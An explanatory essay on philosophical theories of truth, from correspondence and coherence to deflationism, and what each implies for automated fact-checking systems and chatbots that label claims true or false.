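# Theories of truth and whether machines can judge claims true or false

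## What it takes for a machine to judge a claim true or false

A theory of truth is an account of what it is for a claim to be true. Philosophers have argued over such accounts since antiquity, and they still disagree about whether truth is a match between a claim and the facts, a fit between a claim and other beliefs, or hardly a property at all. People now build programs that label sentences with terms such as "true" or "false", and such a program has to apply some standard, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

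These programs imitate fact-checking, in which someone (usually a journalist) establishes whether a public claim is true and publishes the finding with the evidence. A good deal of fact-checking now happens inside chatbots. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users of the social network X made to two bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Weekly use of chatbots for news in general has also grown, from 7% to 10% globally, according to a University of Oxford summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 report.

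In *@Grok Is This True?*, the two bots' ratings of the same post matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must have been wrong in those cases if both were judging the same claim and used "true" in the same sense, but neither assumption is safe.

### True, verified, justified, believed, sincerely said

Several things can go right with a claim, and its being true is only one of them.

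If a flipped coin rolls down a drain and lands heads where nobody will ever look, the claim that it landed heads is true, even though nobody will ever verify it. This example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which treats truth as a matter of how things are and verification as a matter of what anyone can show. A belief can also be true but unjustified, meaning that it lacks adequate support from evidence. This is the case if William is sure, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails, and it does. A belief can also be justified but false, as when spectators have good reason to expect the home side to lose because it is far behind late in a match, but it wins in the final seconds.

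Believing a claim does not make it true either. In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter from 1912, the philosopher Bertrand Russell used the example of Charles I, whom Parliament's men beheaded in 1649. Anyone who believes that the king died in bed is wrong because of an event outside their own mind, no matter how vivid the belief is or how carefully they formed it.

Sincerity differs from the others because it concerns the speaker rather than the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe but wants someone else to believe. The statement does not have to be false. A shopkeeper who thinks a rival shop is open but tells a customer it is closed has lied, even if the rival happened to close early that day. A program that identified lies perfectly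 would therefore flag some true claims and miss false claims that the speaker believed.

These distinctions matter for machines because a fact-checking program works from documents, records of what people believe, and labels people gave to earlier claims. All of these can bear on whether a claim is true, but at best they let the program reach a well-justified verdict, which may still be false.

### Truth-bearers and truth values

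A robbery is neither true nor false, but a report of one is. Philosophers call anything that can be true or false a truth-bearer, and the usual candidates are sentences, beliefs, utterances and propositions, a proposition being what a sentence says in a context. Early in the twentieth century a great deal seemed to hang on the choice between them. It seems to matter less now. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) points out, all the candidates have in common that they are meaningful and so describe the world as being some way, and that is what allows them to be true or false. (Some philosophers, following W. V. Quine, deny that there are any propositions.)

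The logician Alfred Tarski chose sentences as the things that are true or false, mainly because they were convenient. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, added that one must then always relate truth to a particular language, since a sentence that is true in one language may be false or meaningless in another. Even within one language, a sentence's truth can depend on when and where someone uses it. "It is snowing" is true when someone types it in a blizzard and false when someone types it on a clear day. A fact-checking system that stored a verdict for each sentence and reused it would therefore make mistakes, even if every verdict was right when first made. Propositions are a better unit for fact-checking, but they are harder to handle because somebody has to work out which proposition a sentence expresses.

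A truth value is a claim's status as true, false or, on some views, something else. Gottlob Frege introduced the term into logic in the 1890s. He treated a predicate as a function like those in arithmetic, except that its output is one of two objects, the True or the False. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) uses the example of the predicate "is a city", which gives the True for Kyiv and the False for Mount Everest.

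A fact-checking program also takes a claim and returns one of a fixed set of labels. But the label is a verdict, which can differ from the claim's truth value. If the program labels "Kyiv is a city" false, it has made an error, and Kyiv is still a city.

Bivalence is the principle that every truth-bearer is either true or false. The philosopher Michael Dummett made accepting or rejecting it the main dividing line between realists, who hold that the world makes every claim true or false whether or not we can find out which, and anti-realists, who doubt this. One example is the claim that there is uranium in some region of the universe too distant for anyone ever to inspect. A realist will say that the claim is true or false, though we will never know which. Someone who equates truth with verifiability has no reason to say that it is either. Vague claims and claims that rest on a false assumption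 also raise doubts about bivalence, and some philosophers allow that such claims may be neither true nor false, which is called a truth-value gap.

Many automated systems have a third label, which is usually compatible with bivalence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes a simple version of the task in which the program chooses between "Supports", "Refutes" and "Not Enough Information". The last label describes the evidence that the program retrieved. It would be correct for a claim about how the coin in the drain landed, even though the coin did land one way or the other.

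### The equivalence schema

Nearly all sides accept one pattern, the equivalence schema: the claim that p is true if and only if p. Any claim can take the place of p. Tarski's version applies to sentences, and the standard instance is this:

> The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The quotation marks on the left make a name for the sentence, so that "is true" has something to describe, while the right side is the sentence itself, which is about snow. Tarski used this pattern to test definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. He required an adequate definition to imply every equivalence of this form for the language in question.

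The pattern seems to be close to what people ordinarily mean. Tarski mentions a group of people of whom only 15% accepted "agreeing with reality" as what they meant by "true", while 90% accepted the plain equivalence for sentences like "it is snowing". (He gives few details of how the questioning went, so the percentages should not carry much weight.)

Under the schema, anyone who asserts that snow is white must be ready to assert that "snow is white" is true, and anyone who rejects one must reject the other. Tarski was explicit that nothing follows about the conditions under which a person may assert that snow is white in the first place. To find out whether snow is white, one has to look at snow. A program with the schema built in could turn "p" into "p is true" and back again without checking whether p is true.

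### What truth is, and how to tell

A definition of truth explains what it is for a claim to be true, while a criterion of truth is a test for finding out whether a claim is true. The difference is roughly that between the definition of gold and a jeweller's test for it. Gold is the element with atomic number 79. A jeweller may test a ring by putting a drop of acid on it. The test works because of what gold is, but surviving the acid is not what makes the ring gold, and a clever fake might survive it too.

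Russell thought that confusing these questions was sure to produce an answer that fitted neither. His example was coherence, the fit between a belief and the rest of what we believe. He accepted it as an important test once we already know some truths, but denied that it was what "true" means, because more than one body of beliefs can be coherent. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fitted everything we know but was not the real past.

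Not everyone accepts that what truth is and how to test for it are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crude form of verificationism that defines truth by a test, holding that a claim is correct just in so far as we could in principle verify it. Some pragmatists hold a related view, that true beliefs are the ones that would stay settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. Much of the dispute between theories of truth is about whether a claim that passed the best possible test could still be false.

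Those who keep the questions apart have no general test for truth. Critics complained that Tarski's definition provides no universal criterion of truth, and that probably nobody will ever find one. Tarski fully agreed but didn't think this counted against his definition, because many respectable notions in logic, mathematics and theoretical physics also lack a general criterion.

Any machine that judges claims true or false uses a criterion, and so do the humans it imitates. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cites an ethnography by Lucas Graves, who found that American fact-checkers reconcile a claim with a web of accepted sources instead of comparing it directly with the world. This practice does not commit them to a coherence theory of truth. They may well think that truth is a match with the facts and that consulting good sources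 is the best available way to detect it. If all the accepted sources turned out to be wrong, someone who used them as a test could say the claim had always been false, while someone who defined truth as agreement with them would have to say the claim used to be true.

### The steps behind a verdict

Any system that issues verdicts has to get through the following steps, although its builders may take some of them without noticing.

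1. Fix a meaning for "true". This can happen by default. A program that calls a claim true whenever a certain database contains it is treating presence in the database as truth.
2. Extract a claim, which means getting from a sentence that somebody wrote to a proposition definite enough to check.
3. Choose a verdict scale, the set of labels that the system may give.
4. Obtain an answer key, the human labels against which the builders train or score the system. The usual name for it is "ground truth".
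5. Gather evidence.
6. Decide which label the evidence supports.

Research has concentrated on the end of this list. The basic design in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* has two modules, one that retrieves the most relevant documents and another that picks a label. Professional fact-checkers do much more. Kekatos and colleagues divide the fact-checkers' routine into nine stages: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. "Construct" means writing the claim in checkable form, with a definite quantity, period, population and measure. They found no formal specification of this stage in the 121 works they sorted. Some systems rewrite a sentence so that it can stand alone, for instance by replacing "she" with a name. That helps, but it does not determine which years or statistics the claim is about.

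Fact-checking organisations use different verdict scales. One uses a six-point "Truth-O-Meter", and another uses a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable". There is no agreed way to translate between them, so a system trained on one organisation's labels has not learned to apply another's.

The reliability of the answer key limits what any accuracy score can mean. For a sample of 100 posts, *@Grok Is This True?* reports that human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly lower, while versions of Grok accessed through its programming interface agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. These figures measure agreement, and the human checkers disagreed too often for 54.5% to be read as the share of posts that Grok got right.

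Kekatos and colleagues argue that a label alone doesn't show whether the system was right, because confident mistakes look the same as correct answers. They want each verdict to come with a "warrant", a separate, independently checkable statement of what the system guaranteed and on what grounds.

### An invented example

Suppose somebody posts this about a fictional city: "Crime doubled after the mayor cut the police budget."

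| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded offences | 20,000 | 22,400 | up 12% |
| Robberies | 410 | 800 | up 95% |
| Police budget | 100 million | 102 million | up 2%; down about 3% in real terms |

Prices rose 5% over the same period, so the budget bought about 3% less even though it grew in nominal terms. Crime rose just as much in similar cities that made no cuts.

If "crime" means all recorded offences, it did not come close to doubling. If it means only robbery, 800 is just 20 short of double, and few people would object. The mayor cut the budget in real terms but raised it in cash terms, and both are ordinary ways to talk about budgets. Taken literally, "after" only puts events in order, but most readers will take it to mean that the cut caused the crime, and the evidence from other cities counts against that.

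The difficulty here comes from the earlier steps of deciding what the sentence claims and which labels the checker can use. More evidence would not help much, since the figures are already available and undisputed. A checker limited to "true" and "false" would probably pick "false", because "crime" with no qualification most naturally means all crime. But a reader who saw only that label could easily conclude that robbery had held steady, or that the police had more to spend.

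## Choosing a meaning for "true": correspondence, coherence, pragmatist and pluralist accounts

Anyone who labels the post about the mayor "false" relies on some meaning of "false". According to the correspondence theory, truth is a match with the facts, and according to the coherence theory, it is a fit with other beliefs. Pragmatist and other epistemic theories define truth by what inquiry would establish. Pluralists think truth consists in different things in different subjects.

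In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 51.4% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.5% deflationism (the view that truth has no nature to discover), 10.2% an epistemic theory and 16.8% something else. Respondents could pick several answers, so the figures total more than 100%. Coherence and pluralism were not separate options, though philosophers usually count coherence as an epistemic theory. Support for correspondence was about the same in 2009, when 50.8% of respondents from 99 leading departments favoured it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*.

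### Correspondence

Aristotle held that people speak truly when they affirm what is the case or deny what is not. Russell and G. E. Moore gave the idea its modern form early in the twentieth century, holding that a belief is true when a fact corresponds to it and false when none does. A fact in this sense is something like snow's being white, rather than a thing such as snow. Things alone are not enough to make a claim true, because "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann" involve the same two people and the same relation, but one can be true while the other is false. Philosophers call whatever makes a claim true its truth-maker, a term that leaves open whether truth-makers are facts, events or objects.

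The usual argument for the correspondence theory is that it is obvious. Descartes said he had never doubted what truth was, and Kant took the definition for granted. This argument is somewhat weak, since a critic can reply that "corresponds to the facts" is only a long way of saying "true". A better argument is that the theory explains why the truth of a claim, such as that Charles I was beheaded, doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it.

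Negative claims are awkward for the correspondence theory. It is true that there are no hobbits, but it is unclear what real thing this truth could correspond to (Rasmussen 2018, *Truth, correspondence theory of*). Russell accepted negative facts. The philosopher David Armstrong instead proposed one extra fact, that the positive facts are all the facts there are. Fact-checkers face a similar problem. To show that no councillor voted against a budget, they need the list of votes and a reason to think it is complete.

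A different objection has probably turned more people against the correspondence theory. According to this objection, to know that a belief corresponds to reality, we would have to step outside our own minds and compare the belief with reality as it is in itself. Nobody can do that, so if truth were correspondence, we could never know anything about the world.

The reply is that this objection confuses what truth is with how to tell whether something is true. Water is H2O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before they knew any chemistry, and a chemist can still identify water by tasting it. Similarly, a person can find out that a belief is true without comparing it with a fact. Someone who sees a cat on a mat simply comes to believe that it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that rival theories may be no better off, since it may be no easier to find out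 whether a belief coheres with all of one's other beliefs.

A machine built on the correspondence account could therefore use any test that works, including measurements, archives and agreement among witnesses. But its builders would have to accept that a claim could pass every test they had and still be false.

### Whether a neural network can use correspondence

In *Truth Machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) argued that connectionist models, which are neural networks that learn patterns from data, have no procedure for verifying claims because they have no access to any reality outside their data. The model they studied was InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, but they applied the argument to connectionist models in general. They imagined a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500. It would put the earth at the centre of the universe and would never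 look for observations that might show otherwise.

As evidence, Munn and colleagues also gave several GPT-3 and InstructGPT models the words "Two plus two equals" 100 times and recorded the next word. Larger models got the sum wrong up to a quarter of the time. Munn and colleagues attributed the errors to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the Party can declare that the answer is five, an error that people quote far more than any other. Further training on human feedback removed the mistake from all but one model.

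This is the old objection that we cannot step outside our minds, applied to a machine, and the old reply still answers part of it. If the pre-1500 machine happened to output "the earth goes round the sun", the sentence would be true because of the earth and the sun, whatever was in the training data. So its builders can still use "true" in the correspondence sense, even though the machine lacks a good test of whether a sentence is true.

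Tools can give a machine evidence that does not depend on what people have written. If a system runs code to add two and two, the result does not depend on how often people quote Orwell's "two plus two makes five". A thermometer reading depends on the temperature of the room. With a telescope, a machine trained only on text from before 1500 could have recorded the phases of Venus, which the standard earth-centred astronomy of the time could not explain. Search helps less because it mostly returns more text that people wrote, but that text can be newer than the training data and can come from someone who observed the facts directly. Human fact-checkers also depend on this kind of testimony.

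So the claim does not hold for systems that have search, sensors and code execution, even when a neural network is at their core. Munn and colleagues partly accept this. They recommended adding some form of "reality" layer to language models, and cited a project in which an AI agent explores a virtual world and learns from its mistakes. Their argument fairly described text-only models in 2022, but it does not establish a limit on connectionism. Part of the worry remains, because the network still determines when the system takes a measurement and how the result is interpreted. A network that has learned to predict low room temperatures might attribute a reading of 31 degrees to a faulty thermometer.

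### Coherence

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true because of how it relates to other beliefs. Consistency is too weak a relation, because "the coin in the drain landed heads" and "the coin in the drain landed tails" are each consistent with everything anyone knows, yet they cannot both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, more plausible versions require that the system of beliefs entails the claim, or that the claim and the system help to explain each other.

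Coherentists also disagree about which system of beliefs a true proposition must cohere with. James Young chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that people now believe. Others choose what people would believe once inquiry had gone as far as it could, or what an omniscient being would believe.

Brand Blanshard argued for the coherence theory of truth in 1939 from the way we test beliefs, which is by seeing whether they cohere with our other beliefs. If truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match the world, so coherence would not be a test of truth. Since it is one, he concluded, truth is not correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this works only if coherence is an infallible test. If it is just a good one, we should expect a coherent set of beliefs to be wrong sometimes, as a fake gold ring sometimes passes a jeweller's acid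 test. Rescher's reply seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument.

The main objection to the coherence theory is Russell's, that a novelist's consistent fiction would count as true. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions and "Jane Austen died in her bed" with another, so the theory needs to explain why only the second is true. Coherentists reply that the set must be one that people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen hangs. Ralph Walker then asked what makes it true that people believe one set and not the other. If it is a fact about people, then at least one truth seems to depend on a fact and not on coherence. If it is true because people believe that they believe the set, the same question arises about that further belief. Young responds that there can be a fact about what people believe without that fact making the claim that they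 believe it true.

Another way to keep fictions out is to require the system to include what people see and measure. This excludes most novels, but more than one system could remain, because two theories can fit the same observations equally well. The requirement also raises the question of why observations deserve special treatment. The natural answer, that the world causes them, sounds much more like correspondence. A coherentist would have to say something like "our other beliefs support trusting our senses".

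### Computing coherence

A program can apply the coherence test literally, using a method called coherence-driven inference that goes back to work by Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt in the 1990s. Thagard himself rejects coherence as a theory of truth because he thinks it gives minds too large a part in making things true. People nearly always had to build the graphs the method needs by hand, until Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tried using language models to build them in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*.

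1. List the claims. Each becomes a point in a graph.
2. Judge every pair. Two claims get a link of +1 if they bear on each other and are consistent, a link of −1 if they conflict, and no link if they are independent.
3. Consider every way of splitting the claims into two groups. A split gains a point for each conflicting pair that it separates and loses a point for each consistent pair that it separates.
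4. Take the split with the highest score.
5. Accept one group as probably true and reject the other. The most common way to choose is to give priority to direct observations.

If U is one of the groups and A(u, v) is the link between claims u and v, the score is:

> coherence(U) = −Σ A(u, v), summed over every u in U and every v outside U

Huntsman and Thomas give an example with five claims about a house:

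- A: The living room is hot.
- B: The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold.
- C: The kitchen is bright.
- D: The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot.
- E: The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold.

The conflicting pairs are A–B, B–D and D–E. The consistent pairs are A–E, B–C, B–E and C–D. The other three pairs have no room in common, so they get no link. The claims can be split in 16 ways, counting the one that leaves them all together. Five splits tie for the best score, and the others score 0 or less.

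| One group | Other group | Conflicts separated | Consistent pairs separated | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | A, B, C, E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C, D | A, B, E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | B, C, E | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, D | B, E | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A, E | B, C, D | 2 | 1 | 1 |

This is a small example of Russell's objection, since several systems are equally coherent and nothing in the graph favors one over the others. Some of the groups are also inconsistent. The second row puts A, B and E together, although the living room cannot be both hot and cold. The method allows this because it weighs the penalty for a conflict against other penalties instead of forbidding the conflict.

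Suppose thermometers show that all three rooms are hot. A and D are then observations, and the program has to accept both. Only the third and fourth rows put A and D in the same group. Both rows reject B and E, but they differ over C. The temperature doesn't show whether the kitchen is bright, so somebody would have to go and look.

Without observations, the method can get real facts wrong. In an example about the Netherlands, all the top-scoring groups that Huntsman and Thomas list contain the false claim that The Hague is the capital, presumably because it fits well with the parliament and the prime minister being there. A group with the correct capital, Amsterdam, scored nearly as high.

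Finding the best split can also be impractical for large graphs, though not for small ones. Each added claim doubles the number of splits, so 50 claims have more than 500 trillion, and no known method quickly finds the best one in every case.

Judgements about whether two claims are consistent can also be faulty. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, had two early versions of ChatGPT rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10. The older one, version 3.5, sometimes gave 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the earth is flat", on the grounds that science supports one and contradicts the other. The two claims do not conflict, and the model had judged whether each was true instead of whether they were consistent. Version 4 did not make this mistake.

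Even perfect ratings of pairs would miss some contradictions. Any two of the claims "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies" are consistent, but all three cannot be true together. Huntsman and Thomas describe an extension of the method that relates three or more claims at once.

### Pragmatist and epistemic accounts

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, held in the 1870s that the true opinion is the one on which everybody who investigates would agree in the end. A century later Hilary Putnam proposed that a claim is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal conditions for inquiry. Both definitions allow that everyone alive today may be wrong about something. This makes them much more plausible than equating truth with current opinion, or with whatever is useful to believe. (A patient's false confidence in a sugar pill may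 be very useful.)

One argument for such definitions starts from how people use language. A child learns to say "it's raining" in circumstances that the child and the adults nearby can recognise. If a sentence gets its meaning from the circumstances in which people make a practice of asserting it, people must be able to recognise those circumstances. It is then hard to see how a sentence could get a truth condition that nobody could ever detect. Young uses an argument like this to support the coherence theory, but it would also support other epistemic theories.

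There seem to be truths that nobody could find, which is a problem for the view that a claim can be true only if someone could establish it. Either Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, and we can safely assume that no amount of research will ever show which. Defenders reply that the critic is assuming what is in dispute, that a claim can be true when nobody could establish it. This is a fair point about the logic of the debate, but it commits them to saying that "she wrote exactly ten" is neither true nor false, which is difficult to accept about something she either did or didn't do.

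In 1963, Frederic Fitch published an argument that does not rely on examples of this kind. Suppose that the coin in the drain landed heads and that nobody ever knows it. Then the claim "the coin landed heads, and nobody ever knows that it did" is true. But nobody could know this claim, because knowing it would require knowing that the coin landed heads, which would make the second half false. So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know. Some defenders respond by restricting their theory to claims that someone could know without contradiction. This restriction blocks the argument, but it looks rather ad hoc.

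If a machine were built on an epistemic account, each verdict would be a forecast that the claim would survive further investigation. In everyday use its verdicts might match those of a machine built on correspondence, but the two accounts would differ over a claim like the one about Austen's ten sentences. A correspondence theorist would say the claim has a truth value even if the right label is "Not Enough Information". If no possible inquiry could settle the claim, an epistemic theorist would deny that there is any further fact for the verdict to match.

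### Consensus as a theory of truth for language models

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, proposed a theory of truth specifically for chatbots. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning (what follows from it and what it follows from) rather than from the part of the world it represents. They pair this with a consensus theory of truth, which holds that a community of language users determines what is true.

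Their argument goes roughly like this. A model that handles only text has no senses. Its only contact with the world is through people, who write the training text, rate the answers and type the prompts, and people can change all of these at will. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to repeat the new sentence. So nothing guarantees that the model represents the world, and correspondence is the wrong theory for it. What it does have is a practice of correction. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

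> loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ converts the gap between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Arai and Tsugawa interpret this feedback as norms about what the chatbot should say, and conclude that truth is established in the interaction between people and the model.

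This is largely right as a description of how chatbots learn what to say. Whether an answer is true affects the formula only to the extent that raters prefer true answers. But the consensus theory has a serious problem as a theory of truth. If every text and every rater said that apples were rainbow-coloured, the theory would make that sentence true, but apples would look just as they do now. Arai and Tsugawa themselves write that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if truth is independent of consensus.

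Another problem with the argument is that where a claim comes from need not determine what makes it true. Someone blind from birth learns the colours of apples entirely from other people. If those people lie, what the blind person says about the colours is false because the apples are not those colours.

A defender could say that the relevant community includes everyone who can look at an apple, not just the raters. Brandom also distinguishes what people take to be correct from what is correct. Both points make the theory more plausible but weaken its link to chatbots, because the preferences of a few raters then become fallible evidence of what is correct. InstructGPT had 40 raters, and Munn and colleagues note that the raters disagreed significantly.

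### Pluralism

Correspondence seems right for claims about ladders and budgets. It is less convincing for "that joke is funny" or "cruelty is wrong", because it is hard to say what in the world would match them. Coherence is more plausible for law, where a ruling has to fit statutes and earlier rulings, but less plausible for claims about ladders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) calls this the scope problem. Pluralists respond that there is more than one way of being true.

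Anyone who accepts that there are moral facts can say that true moral claims correspond to them. In the PhilPapers survey, 62.1% of respondents favoured moral realism, which is roughly the view that such facts exist.

Crispin Wright, who began the current debate in 1992, started from platitudes about truth, such as that to assert something is to present it as true, and that a claim can be true without being justified. He argued that different properties can satisfy these platitudes in different subjects. The property may be correspondence for claims about physical objects, and what he calls superassertibility for ethical claims. A claim is superassertible if there is good reason to accept it and there still would be however much more we learned. Michael Lynch describes truth as a job that different properties can do, much as a key or a fingerprint can open a door.

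Arguments that combine subjects cause difficulties for pluralists. Consider this one:

1. Officials who mislead the public act wrongly.
2. The mayor is an official who misled the public.
3. So the mayor acted wrongly.

The argument is valid, which normally means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. But suppose the first premise is true because it is superassertible and the second because it corresponds to a fact. A strong pluralist, who thinks no single truth property belongs to all true claims, has no obvious way to say which property the premises share and pass on to the conclusion.

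Lynch can answer that all three sentences share a more general property, that of having some property that plays the role of truth, and that valid arguments preserve this general property. But every true claim then has the general property, so it looks very much like truth itself, and the view starts to resemble the single theory that pluralists wanted to avoid. Another option is to say that "true" in the definition of validity is only a convenient way to generalise, as deflationists think it always is. That raises the question of why the other truth properties are needed.

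A fact-checking system built on pluralism would sort claims by subject and apply a different standard to each. It might check budget claims against financial records and judge legal claims by their fit with statutes and precedents. Its builders would not need to be pluralists, since a correspondence theorist can also use different tests for different subjects. But for a pluralist, sorting a claim wrongly is worse than choosing a poor test, because the system would then be testing for the wrong property. Many ordinary claims also involve more than one subject. "The mayor's heartless cuts cost 40 jobs" is about both job losses and whether the cuts were heartless, and payroll records could confirm only the job losses.

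## Deflationism: whether there is a property of truth to detect

Correspondence theorists, coherentists, pragmatists and pluralists all assume that truth has a nature, or several. Deflationists deny this. They think that "it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" says little or nothing more than "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela", and that philosophers have not found the nature of truth because there isn't one.

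Paul Horwich argues in *Truth* (1998) that grammar misleads people about truth. The phrase "is magnetic" picks out a feature of the world, and physicists worked out what that feature is. Because "is true" has the same form, people expect truth to have a hidden structure too. If Horwich is right, a truth detector, unlike a magnetometer, would have no such feature to respond to.

### From Frege to Horwich

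Frege remarked in 1918 that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". He was not a full deflationist, because he also thought true sentences name an object, the True. The American philosopher Theodore de Laguna had gone further in 1916. According to Katzav's *Theodore de Laguna's discovery of the deflationary view of truth*, his may be the first published statement of deflationism. De Laguna later added that truth means something different for each claim. For example, the truth of the claim that Paris is in France just means that Paris is in France.

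Philosophers largely forgot de Laguna, and the better-known source of deflationism is Frank Ramsey's half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). Ramsey held that putting "it is true that" in front of "Caesar was murdered" may add emphasis or suit the style, but doesn't change the meaning. "He is always right" is harder to analyse because it doesn't spell out what he asserts. Ramsey read it as "for all p, if he asserts p, then p". English speakers end this with "then p is true" because the sentence seems to lack a verb, but whatever replaces p already has one. He concluded that there is no separate problem of truth, and that the hard problem is what it is to judge or assert something.

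In 1970, W. V. Quine applied the idea to sentences. Quotation marks around "snow is white" turn it into a name for a sentence, and adding "is true" cancels them, so we are talking about snow again. He called this disquotation. Hartry Field developed a version in which calling an utterance true adds nothing to what it already means to the speaker. McGee explains in *Two Conceptions of Truth?* that Field also suggested there are two useful conceptions of truth, disquotational and correspondence.

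Horwich's own view, minimalism, treats truth as a property of propositions, but one with no underlying nature. His theory of truth consists only of the infinitely many instances of the equivalence schema. For example, the proposition that quarks exist is true if and only if quarks exist. There are matching instances for "lying is bad" and for claims on every other subject.

### What deflationists agree on

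Despite these differences, most deflationists accept three theses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), which its authors revised in June 2026:

1. The equivalence schema captures everything significant about truth.
2. Truth has no underlying nature.
3. We have the word "true" because it lets us generalise.

Tarski, who used the schema only to test definitions, did not accept the first thesis.

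The entry illustrates the second thesis with two truths: Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the earth orbits the sun. The political history of Venezuela explains the first and the physics of the solar system explains the second, and these explanations are unrelated. By contrast, common descent explains why bats and whales are both mammals. Truth is more like being a game, because no single explanation covers why chess and catch both count as games.

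A correspondence theorist will say that there is a common explanation after all: both claims correspond to facts. Ramsey answered that "it is a fact that Caesar was murdered" is just another way of saying that Caesar was murdered.

The word "true" is still useful for generalizing. Suppose that Jones trusts Smith completely. We can express this trust for a single claim by saying "if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs". To cover everything she might say, we would need something like "whatever Smith says, if she says it, then it", which is not English. Instead, we can say "everything Smith says is true". The word also helps when we don't know what the claim was. In Horwich's example, someone who trusts Oscar's judgement about food doesn't quite hear him say that eels are good. They cannot yet conclude that eels are good, but they can believe that what Oscar said is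 true.

There is a technical gap in this story. Anyone who understands "true" and "if" seems able to know that every claim of the form "if p, then p" is true. But a proof can use only finitely many premises, and no finite number of instances of the schema is enough to prove the general claim. Horwich replies that anyone who sees how to prove one case can see that the same proof would work for any other. Zhang and Horsten (2023) defend a formal version of this reply, which uses what logicians call reflection rules to get from the provability of each case to the general claim. This looks like a reasonable repair, but it concedes that the instances are not enough by themselves. (Critics also object that adding a theory of truth to arithmetic can yield new theorems about numbers, which is odd if truth is insubstantial.)

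### Why there may be no general truth detector

By the equivalence schema, a machine can judge whether it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela just by judging whether Caracas is the capital of Venezuela. For that it might consult the country's constitution. To judge whether it is true that the earth orbits the sun, it needs astronomy. Once it has answered both questions, it does not have to check whether the claims are also true. So the machine has no single task of detecting truth and instead needs a different method for each subject matter.

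A metal detector can find both coins and nails because both conduct electricity. According to deflationists, true claims share no such feature, so a machine could not detect truth in this way.

One machine can still cover many subjects. A language model covers both Caracas and the solar system, and so does an encyclopedia. But the encyclopedia is right about Caracas because somebody checked political sources, and about the earth's orbit because somebody relied on astronomers, so its accuracy on capitals is only weak evidence of its accuracy on orbits. Similarly, a direction in a language model's activations that separates true from false statements about geography may not do so for medicine.

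Horwich explains the reliability of instruments in the same piecemeal way. Applied to a thermometer, his explanation goes like this:

1. Using the thermometer leads us to believe that it reads, say, 31 degrees.
2. If we believe that it reads 31, it probably does.
3. By the laws of nature, the thermometer nearly always reads 31 when the room is at 31 degrees, and hardly ever otherwise.
4. If we believe that it reads 31, we infer that the room is at 31 degrees.

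So the thermometer will probably give us true beliefs about the temperature. None of the steps mentions truth, and the third would be completely different for a pregnancy test.

We still need the word "true" to describe a system's overall performance. "Most of this system's answers are true" generalises over answers on many subjects, and without the word we would have to go through the possible combinations of answers one by one. Suppose a system asserts that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, that the earth orbits the sun and that The Hague is the capital of the Netherlands. An evaluator checks each answer by a suitable method, finds that only the first two hold, and reports an accuracy of two thirds. Deflationism gives no reason to skip this measurement. The philosopher Michael Friedman thought that testing the reliability of our methods required a notion of truth reducible to physics.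 *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* rejects this view, and the evaluator's count does not seem to require such a notion.

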